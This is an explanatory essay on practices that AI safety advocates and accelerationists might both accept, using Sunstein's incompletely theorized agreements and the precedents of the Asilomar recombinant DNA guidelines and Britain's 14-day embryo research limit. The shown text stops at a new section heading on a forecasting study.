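# Where AI safety advocates and accelerationists agree on specific practices

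## The two camps and what it means to agree on a practice

People who build artificial intelligence, invest in it or write laws about it disagree about how fast it should advance. AI safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want to constrain its development; some want to slow it. Accelerationists think faster development is better overall and resist rules that would slow it. For decades only a few academics and bloggers took the extinction argument seriously. The argument became a public dispute in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and by the November 2026 US midterm elections both sides were funding campaigns.

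People who disagree about how fast AI should be developed can still agree on many practices. For example, two people can disagree about whether AI will ever threaten anyone's life and both want AI laboratories to protect against theft. It is less clear which specific requirements and prohibitions both camps accept, such as a published safety plan, testing by outsiders, or a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and whether they still accept them once someone proposes to enforce them.

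### The case for caution

Much of the safety argument depends on what AI is compared to. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, described two possibilities in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk. AI may be another invention like the printing press, which alarmed people and then plainly improved their lives, or it may be more like the arrival of a more capable species that displaces a less capable one, which is a much rarer event. People usually deal with a dangerous technology after it has done some damage, as they did with smog. Safety advocates argue that this approach fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to learn from it.

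How much caution is warranted depends on the chance of disaster. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that if it is one in a thousand, the benefits of speed far outweigh it, but if it is one in two, carrying on as before would be crazy. Between 1% and 10%, the answer is unclear. Both men's estimates were in that range, with Buterin at 8% or 9% and Wiblin at around 10%.

The best-known safety text of the period is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the signatories asked laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They also wanted new systems of auditing, certification, monitoring and regulation. More than a thousand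 people signed at the start, many of them AI technologists.

Those requests have since diverged. Some safety advocates still want a halt. Others would let development continue under binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The 2026 proposals for "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast capabilities advance without necessarily stopping, fall between these positions. So some safety advocates may see a testing rule as their goal, while others see it as a lesser substitute for what they want.

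### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted its claim that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen wrote that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The reasoning is that if AI will help to cure diseases, people die because of each month of delay, but nobody counts these deaths because the people can't be identified. A precaution that delays AI therefore leads to deaths, even if it seems harmless.

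Buterin agrees that delaying technology does great harm, and one section of his own essay is about this. The weak point in Andreessen's argument is the word "any", because his conclusion holds only if going faster causes few deaths itself, which is what the two camps dispute.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is the most radical strand of this camp. According to The New Atlantis, e/acc followers worry that anxiety about technology has become so entrenched that it could put an end to technology itself.

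Investors have also made a narrower case. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. They argued that start-ups that become dominant enter politics and help create regulations that keep newcomers out. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Andreessen and Horowitz blame it for monopolies and stagnation. They also treat American technological supremacy as a political cause in its own right. They promised to back supporters of start-ups in either party, and to work in good faith with politicians who are sympathetic but have concerns.

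The manifesto and the agenda lead to different conclusions about a rule that binds only the largest developers. The capture argument hardly applies to such a rule, but the rule still slows some developers down, which conflicts with the manifesto. An accelerationist who mainly fears capture might therefore accept it, but one who believes the manifesto's sentence about murder cannot.

Officials who favour light regulation may have other goals that conflict with it. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised an AI policy that would be highly deregulatory, cripple America's adversaries and "center American workers". Deregulated AI could take over some of those workers' jobs. UnHerd (2025) read the combination of promises as a sign that distinct factions were shaping the administration's policy.

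### Divisions inside the camps

Dividing the debate into two camps is a simplification. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), written just after the midterms, identifies six groups in American AI politics. Gage's Tech Right corresponds roughly to the accelerationists. Its members believe that AI means abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws (preemption). Her AI Safety faction wants binding rules for frontier developers now and wants the issue to be bipartisan. The other four are AI Ethics, the AI Populists, the MAGA Populists and the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

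The AI Populists show why the labels matter. They are concerned about who controls AI and don't particularly object to the technology, but a widely used tracker of campaign money classifies them as "pro-safety", together with people whose main fear is the technology itself.

In November 2026, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Gage describes this as the fight in which AI Populists and MAGA Populists line up against the Tech Right. Left and right agreed on a specific issue, but neither populist group is the safety camp, and the accelerationists lost the vote, so the result is not evidence that safety advocates and accelerationists agree.

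Party affiliation is also a poor predictor of which camp someone belongs to. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Elon Musk, Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz on one side of a split among Republicans, and Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson on the other. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. The conservative sceptics in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* worry about jobs, families and the power of a small elite, and propose limits on children's access to chatbots or on data centre construction.

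Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a progressive leader in Congress, is looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance. It also covers Humans First, which claims to speak for Donald Trump's base but, according to one source familiar with the administration, has no influence in the White House.

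A company can also have ties to both camps. Anthropic builds frontier models in competition with OpenAI and Google, and it has also given $40 million to a nonprofit in the network that campaigns for binding rules on such models. A charitable explanation is that a company that thinks restraint is wise loses less if its rivals must show restraint as well. A less charitable one, based on the capture argument, is that an established developer asks for rules because it can afford to comply with them. Both may be true of the same company, and we can't tell from its support for a rule which explanation applies.

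Buterin deliberately takes a position between the two camps. His late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" set out what he calls "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology, above all the technology that protects people. He illustrated it with three versions of an internet meme about a traveller on a road. In the accelerationist version, a bear chases the traveller along a single road towards a bright castle, so the only danger is going too slowly. In the pessimist's version, the road leads to a dark castle and the good place lies alongside or behind. In Buterin's version, the bear is still there but the road forks, so the traveller has to keep moving and choose a path.

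Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained that he had taken two fears seriously. Safety advocates fear an AI that kills everyone. Many of their opponents are more afraid of a single powerful organisation, set up to control AI, that nobody could ever escape.

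Sharing Buterin's essay, though, doesn't commit anyone to his specific proposals. In January 2025, as Bitcoinist reported, he suggested starting with legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want a "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware. The chips in the most powerful machines would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies, which could withhold them in an emergency to cut the world's computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two. Such a pause would be a deceleration, and it is hard to see how the manifesto's author could share the proposal with approval.

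Buterin also disagrees with people who want to stop building. According to Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he rejected the senator's proposed halt to AI data centres, preferring the ability to cut computing power when needed. A month later, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. That question was evidently still unsettled after two and a half years of goodwill towards d/acc.

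### The other dispute, between safety and ethics

Safety advocates also have an older quarrel with people who work on AI ethics, meaning the harm that existing systems do through, for example, surveillance or poor working conditions for the people who label data. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) called the two sides "doomers" and "ethicists". Ethicists often see talk of extinction as hype or a deliberate distraction from present harm, while doomers often treat present harm as trivial compared with what they fear.

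Arnold and Toner drew up an agenda that people concerned with existential risk and people concerned with tech ethics could each support for their own reasons. They wanted more AI expertise in government, a proper science of measuring AI systems, third-party audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for harm. It is a good agenda, and parts of it recur in almost every later negotiation. But both groups already wanted AI regulated, and Arnold and Toner offered the agenda as a way to beat the technology companies and investors who did not. They noted that a venture capitalist's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Agreement between the two groups is useful to them, but it leaves open whether the manifesto's author would accept any of the proposals.

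### Agreeing on what to do

Practice-level agreement means that opposed groups accept that the same action should be required or forbidden, whatever their reasons. People also use "agreement" to mean several other things that are easy to confuse with this.

People with different forecasts about AI can still want the same precaution. Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) describes a field in which some people expect AI to do all human cognitive work soon and others think that impossible. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, compares taking such a precaution to buying a fire extinguisher, which people do without expecting their house to burn down. People who share a forecast can also disagree about policy. Buterin's estimate of 8% or 9% would persuade some people to stop building data centres, but it did not persuade him.

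Shared values do not guarantee agreement on a practice either. Andreessen and Buterin both think technology has made human life enormously better, but only Buterin has proposed a way to limit the world's computing power. Shared principles are the most misleading case, because everybody can sign a statement like "AI should be safe," which does not commit a company to any specific action by any deadline.

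The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement of this kind "incompletely theorized." Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about the fundamental principle. Two judges may both hold that the police should not have searched a car, one because of a concern for privacy and the other because of a distrust of the state, and they can explain the ruling without relying on either philosophy. Sunstein argued that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extended the idea to democratic discussion and opened with a passage from John Stuart Mill on how people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

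Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished agreements on abstract formulations, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular doctrines and practices. Abstract formulations help people write a constitution because each side can endorse the phrase and argue about its meaning later, while agreements on particulars let people live under it. "AI should be safe" is an abstract formulation, so agreeing on it does not count as practice-level agreement, which requires agreement on particulars.

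The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or moral philosophies each find reasons within their own beliefs to support the same principles of justice. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) compares it with Sunstein's idea and summarizes their shared advice as "go shallow". Sunstein's version is shallower, since his judges need to agree only about the car. Rawls's still requires agreement on principles, and that agreement is supposed to hold a political community together for a long time.

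In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They thought an incompletely theorized agreement suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their candidates for such agreements included norms for publishing research that people could misuse, rules for military AI, and measures against AI-made disinformation. They hoped to reconcile scholars worried about AI's near-term effects with scholars worried about its long-term effects, much the same dispute that Arnold and Toner took up three years later.

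Extending the proposal to accelerationists is harder than it looks because it assumes that AI's problems are urgent. Stix and Maas acknowledged that they were making this assumption and that others might contest it. Most people in their own field would not, but accelerationists do, and for many of them this disagreement is central to their position.

### Whether the quarrel comes back

An agreement that leaves out the reasons may only postpone the conflict. Two groups can accept the same sentence while each reads its own aims into it, and the dispute resumes when someone has to write the definitions. Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out where the common ground stops. They also feared that people would settle on something vague, like "responsible AI development", when they needed something specific, like a certification scheme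 with named tests. The parties would then stop arguing about principles without gaining a policy.

Sunstein's answer is that parties who would fall out over the details should start with the details, and offer no more theory than the decision requires. People who agree on a slogan only until its terms are defined have not agreed on particulars. Sunstein also values agreements on particulars while the deeper dispute continues, because they keep a society stable and let people who disagree show one another respect.

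This is a good answer to the problem of slogans. It helps less with new cases, which arise constantly in AI, because a rule about one kind of model gives no guidance on the next kind. Judges also have to decide the case, so they have a reason to keep looking for something narrow enough to agree on. In lobbying, by contrast, accelerationists can walk away, and the usual result is then no rule, which many of them prefer. An agreement they accept anyway is therefore stronger evidence than one between judges.

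*Nonpartisan AI safety*, an internet forum post that seeks common ground, runs into the same difficulty. It proposes research that would be useful if AI turns out to be harmless and would prevent disaster if it doesn't, such as how to stop an AI from breaking the law on a user's behalf and how to find out why an AI did something. It argues that accelerationists might consider such work a low priority but could hardly object to it, which seems right. But it also suggests that successful research could support laws requiring every AI model to use the results, and accelerationists would have many reasons to oppose such laws.

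### Four checks

Four questions help to tell a practice-level agreement from something that only resembles one.

1. Were both camps really represented?
2. Could an observer recognise a breach?
3. Does the practice cost anyone anything?
4. Did the agreement survive talk of enforcement?

The statements "models should be tested before release" and "an outside body must test, and may block release" sound similar, but the second requires an outside tester and lets it block release.

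Both camps can accept the milder sentence. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted far more than that, and a start-up can oppose regulatory capture and still test its own product. But a breach would be hard to recognise, because the sentence does not specify who tests, for what, or what happens after a bad result. A company that ran one test and ignored the result would have complied. The sentence therefore requires almost nothing new of developers, who test their models anyway. Arnold and Toner wrote in 2024 that developers themselves carried out nearly all the detailed risk assessments, relying on ad hoc attempts to make a system misbehave, and that marketing teams could easily pick out the flattering numbers.

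Under the stronger sentence, a developer must give outside auditors an unreleased model, wait for their review, and accept that they may forbid the launch. That would burden a firm with a single product more than it would burden Google, which is Andreessen and Horowitz's complaint about rules in general. One body would also hold the power to block releases, and the people whose fears Buterin described would want to know who controls it. Even Arnold and Toner, writing for readers who wanted regulation, did not propose letting auditors block a release. They suggested that federal agencies buy certified systems and that a public board oversee the auditors.

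A breach of the stronger sentence is easier to see, because a model either had clearance on the day of its release or did not. The sentence still has gaps, since an "outside" body might be funded by fees from the developer it examines, and "release" might or might not include months of earlier use by the company's own staff.

The two sentences differ most when enforcement comes up. Enforcing the milder one requires somebody to name the tester, the test and the penalty, which brings it close to the stronger one. Accelerationists who agreed with the slogan would then see a gatekeeper. Some safety advocates might also object, if they think measurement is too crude for a pass to mean much and that a certificate would give false comfort. The stronger sentence includes enforcement, so anyone who accepts it has already faced the issue that usually divides the camps.

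## Two earlier compromises: recombinant DNA and embryo research

Biologists have twice worked under detailed rules while people still disagreed about whether their research should go ahead. The dispute in the 1970s was over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and the one in the 1980s was over experiments on human embryos. Both led to specific prohibitions and someone to enforce them. One prohibition, a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, is still British law.

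### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of his experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy.

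By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from unrelated species, and biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that can copy itself in cells. The committee also asked NIH to appoint advisers who would write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting. The research had not yet harmed anyone.

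About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended.

The guests disagreed about how dangerous the work was. James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the categorical restrictions that one working group had drafted. Joshua Lederberg worried that the group's recommendations would become legislation. On the cautious side, Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, alone wrote a minority report proposing to delay work with animal-virus DNA until somebody developed safer organisms to carry it. An activist group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking scientists to continue the moratorium until the public had more say, but the conference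 never formally discussed the letter.

Fredrickson's account suggests two reasons why they reached agreement anyway. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. People who disagreed about the danger could still agree that this was useful. Then, on the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public and the government would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained liability for injuries and mentioned that the secretary of labor might get final authority over the rules. The scientists became more determined to finish the job themselves.

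The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's formula: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." When Berg called a vote on the whole provisional statement, only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Lederberg. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording, and nobody had a final text because the meeting had been amending the draft all morning.

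### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, whatever scale of risk people settle on. It acknowledged that its supporters assessed the risks differently and that early estimates would be partly intuitive. It proposed strict standards at first, which scientists would adjust as they learned more. People who were frightened could accept this because the rules started out strict, as could people who thought the danger negligible, since they expected the rules to loosen soon.

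The principle left NIH's new advisory committee to judge how dangerous particular experiments were. The committee met the day after the conference, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and spent the next year or so writing detailed rules. NIH issued the detailed rules on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than what the scientists had agreed in California, as NIH (1976) pointed out in its announcement.

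Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, described the rules in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Each permitted experiment received a rating on two separate scales, so that one kind of barrier could still protect if the other failed.

The physical scale ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air flowed inward. P4 required an isolated, specially built facility, and few existed.

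The biological scale ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut, with standard carriers for the added DNA. For EK2, researchers had to modify the bacterium or the carrier and show in laboratory tests that the added DNA would almost never survive outside special conditions. EK3 required further proof from tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The NIH director had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system.

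The rating depended on where the added DNA came from. The table gives some ratings for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a random mixture of fragments of an organism's whole genome and so cannot know which genes they are transferring.

| Source of the added DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Low-hazard bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
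| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA had the strictest rating because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in the human body. A researcher who purified a single harmless fragment to 99% could use containment one level lower on either scale. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, so shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA were possible only in the few P4 laboratories.

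The guidelines also banned six kinds of experiment, even in a P4 laboratory, because the consequences would be too serious if containment failed:

- using DNA from dangerous disease organisms or from certain tumour viruses
- transferring genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
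- giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine less useful
- growing more than ten litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, unless the committee granted an exception

A breach of most of these would be fairly easy to recognise. The British guidelines of the same year were similar but did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

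### Grants as enforcement, and the fight in Cambridge

The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and the people it funded. Anyone applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment, and a committee at the applicant's institution had to certify the facilities. The scientists who reviewed the application then checked the applicant's judgement. Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied the same rules to their own grants. No statute required compliance, but an agency could enforce it on researchers who took federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

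LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, thought the system worked partly because most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal. Researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules, he notes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. NIH investigated and imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

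The system did not cover companies that funded their own research. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the committee, which helped, but they could have stopped at any time.

The rules also had to satisfy people who had no stake in the research. Time's *Doomsday* describes how Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and an old adversary of Harvard, convened the city council to try to stop the university's DNA work. He warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend P3 experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's.

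This is better evidence of agreement than the Asilomar vote, because the city council had little to gain from the experiments and could have kept them out. But the compromise did not win over Vellucci, and it is a single case.

### How the rules loosened

Much of the fear had been about *E. coli* K-12 turning into a dangerous germ. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that this was not a serious hazard. The rules did not loosen quickly afterward, even though the guidelines called for a review at least once a year. Walters blames the 1976 text's lack of a clear revision procedure, which meant that a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Members of Congress were also considering a new regulator, which may have made NIH slower to act.

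NIH issued a substantial revision of its recombinant DNA guidelines at the end of 1978. By early 1979 Singer, who had argued for caution from the start, was complaining that the rules were still not loosening fast enough. NIH relaxed them again in 1980, and by about 1982 local institutions were handling the little oversight that remained. By then, some of the organisers of Asilomar had proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code.

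Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most, and considers that delay reasonable given what people knew in 1975. Fredrickson was more critical in his memoir, writing that the rules also made it harder to find out what the real risks were. Some of the restricted experiments could have revealed them.

### What Asilomar left out

The most common criticism is that the scientists regulated themselves. Even Walters, who admired the conference, concedes that the guest list was narrow and the meeting semi-private. This was partly deliberate. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

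Defenders reply that the process opened up afterwards. Before issuing the guidelines, NIH consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. Its expert committee met in public, and in late 1978 NIH added members with a wider range of views. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson wanted open deliberations partly to avoid charges of secrecy. Walters adds that the scientists had raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, which gave the public some reason to trust them. These are good defenses of the NIH rules, but they don't justify the guest list.

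*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a history written for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, suggests that the consensus for which Asilomar is famous might have been weaker if the immunologist Niels Jerne had attended. Jerne, one of three notable absentees the history considers, apparently missed the meeting through illness. His views on scientific independence might have strengthened Watson and Lederberg's opposition.

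The biologist Matthew Meselson was also absent. In discussing his absence, the same history raises the possible use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, which it calls one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The laboratory rules were still incomplete, even if governments were arguably already dealing with weapons through the treaty. P3 laboratories and weakened bacteria protect people from accidents, but are little use against someone who intends to do harm.

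Ethics also received little attention. In the early 1970s, scientists and philosophers argued about whether anyone should genetically alter human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that this question faded between 1975 and 1977, as people worried more about microbes escaping and about who should regulate the research. Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Pembine, Wisconsin, had written to Berg just before the conference to ask about the moral questions.

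The best defence of the narrow agenda is that it limited the argument to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which evidence could answer. Within a few years, most of the people who had disagreed about this no longer did. The moral question remained, and the NIH committee took it up again in the 1980s, when researchers began to propose transferring genes into patients.

### The Warnock committee and its number

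The dispute about embryos was moral, so no experiment could have settled it. The birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), showed that human embryos could live for a time outside the body, and researchers wanted to study them. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes the range of views. Some people think an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, so destroying one for research is wrong in principle. Others think it is a collection of cells that deserves no special protection. Many hold views in between, for example that an embryo's moral status grows as it develops.

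In July 1982 the British government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, they took evidence from around 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, and they knew they could not reconcile the moral views submitted to them.

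The Warnock committee asked how people should treat an embryo, rather than when life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* quotes the committee's explanation that answers to the question of when life begins "are complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". In July 1984 the committee recommended allowing research, under licence, for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

There were several arguments for 14 days:

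- The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people think it is not yet an individual.
- The nervous system begins to form at about day 17. *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* reports that the committee subtracted a few days from this to be safe.
- An American advisory board had already proposed the same limit in 1979, as roughly the time when an embryo finishes implanting in the womb.

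Someone could reject two of these arguments and still accept the limit because of the third, so the limit is a good example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

Warnock defended the 14-day rule on practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." Inspectors only needed to read the laboratory's records to enforce a limit in days, whereas a rule based on the first possible sensation of pain would have required them to settle a scientific dispute about every embryo.

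Seven of the committee's sixteen members signed dissents on embryo research. Three opposed all of it, and four opposed creating embryos specifically to experiment on them. Opponents outside the committee accepted only the parts of the report that suited them. In November 1984 an MP presented a petition from 256 constituents in and around Margate, recorded in Hansard (1984), which welcomed the committee's statement that the law should protect the embryo's status. It was part of a wider petition campaign against any procedure on an embryo that was not solely for that embryo's benefit.

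The limit therefore united people with intermediate views and people with no moral objection. Those who opposed all embryo research lost, but they still gained something, since the alternative might have been research with no limit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first, and created a regulator to license the research. In *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, written for the charity Progress Educational Trust, a lawyer compared the prohibition to a brick wall, because a client who asks about day 15 can simply be told no. Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005) recorded that a House of Commons committee still considered Warnock's approach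 the most ethically sound and pragmatic one.

### When the limit began to cost something

The 1990 Act's 14-day limit barely constrained researchers for 26 years, because human embryos survived only five or six days in the laboratory. In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, kept them alive almost to the limit. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak appeared. Only the British team was legally required to stop. The American team was following an international norm, so the limit had some influence on scientists even where it wasn't law.

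Calls to change the limit soon grew. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, relaxed its own 14-day rule (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). It did not set a new limit, but suggested that reviewers consider longer experiments case by case. This gave up the feature Warnock had valued most, a fixed limit that told scientists in advance what was allowed.

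British proposals to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research have kept a fixed maximum. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator created by the 1990 Act, recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a 30-day maximum, following a review that included a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Researchers who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. The council argued that the extra time could improve IVF and help to explain miscarriages and developmental conditions. It would also let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, from which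 the brain and spinal cord develop.

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* includes two different views of this history. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, said that the limit hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists asked for an extension once it began to restrict them. She wondered whether it had ever been a moral constraint, or only a symbol of what the public would accept. She also noted that the people promising medical benefits stand to gain most directly from a change. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replied in effect that the public should decide, and that the public wants research into miscarriage and stillbirth, which requires studying the stages when things go wrong.

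Smajdor's point is hard to answer, because an agreement to give up something nobody can do is a weak test of whether people agree. But since 2016 the rule has forced British scientists to stop even when they want more time. Embryos now die at day 14 because of the law rather than technical limits, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*.

### Why the two agreements lasted

In both cases outsiders could check whether scientists were complying, though a date is easier to check than a containment rating. Both agreements also had an enforcer with power over nearly all the relevant researchers. In America, a few federal agencies paid for most of the research. In Britain, nobody could legally do research on embryos without a licence from a single regulator. The American agencies' power later weakened because industry's spending on health research tripled, from $6.2 billion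 in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, and overtook the federal government's. Walters, who gives these figures, still recommends the NIH committee's early years as a model for other new fields of biomedical research. But a funder has little power over a company that doesn't need its money. Early American rules on gene synthesis screening had the same weakness because they similarly relied on federal funding.

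The two agreements differed in who took part. Nearly everyone invited to Asilomar wanted to do the research eventually, and they argued about the conditions. The people who wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say sent a letter. Warnock's committee included members who thought all embryo research was wrong, and its report included formal dissents. A near-unanimous vote is easier to get when the strongest opponents are absent, so Warnock's committee is the better example of a rule made by people who disagreed about whether research should go ahead.

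The two compromises also differed in how they could be revised. NIH could loosen its guidelines as evidence came in, and did, though later than it should have. There is no comparable evidence about the moral status of an embryo. The arguments about twinning and the primitive streak are no better or worse than they were in 1984, but researchers can now do more with the extra days. Parliament would have to change the law to move the limit to 28 or 30 days, and the members who think embryo research is wrong would get to vote on it again.

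## Opponents who worked together: a forecasting study and a joint essay

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 22 people with very different estimates of the danger from AI and asked them to spend two months trying to work out together why they disagreed. Their estimates ended almost as far apart as they began. In 2025, writers who had published rival accounts of AI's future wrote a joint essay setting out eleven points they agreed on, several of them specific practices.

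### Adversarial collaboration

The institute used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design and carry out research together. Each side must show it can describe the other's view fairly, and both agree beforehand what evidence would change their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 2003 that the method would bring science closer to its ideal of building knowledge collectively, but few researchers have tried it.

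Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, though serious conflicts were rare, and most thought the results were very good. They seldom gave up their original theories, though one participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Every project in the sample had led to a publication or was close to one, so the survey probably overstates how pleasant the method is.

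### Twenty-two people and one probability

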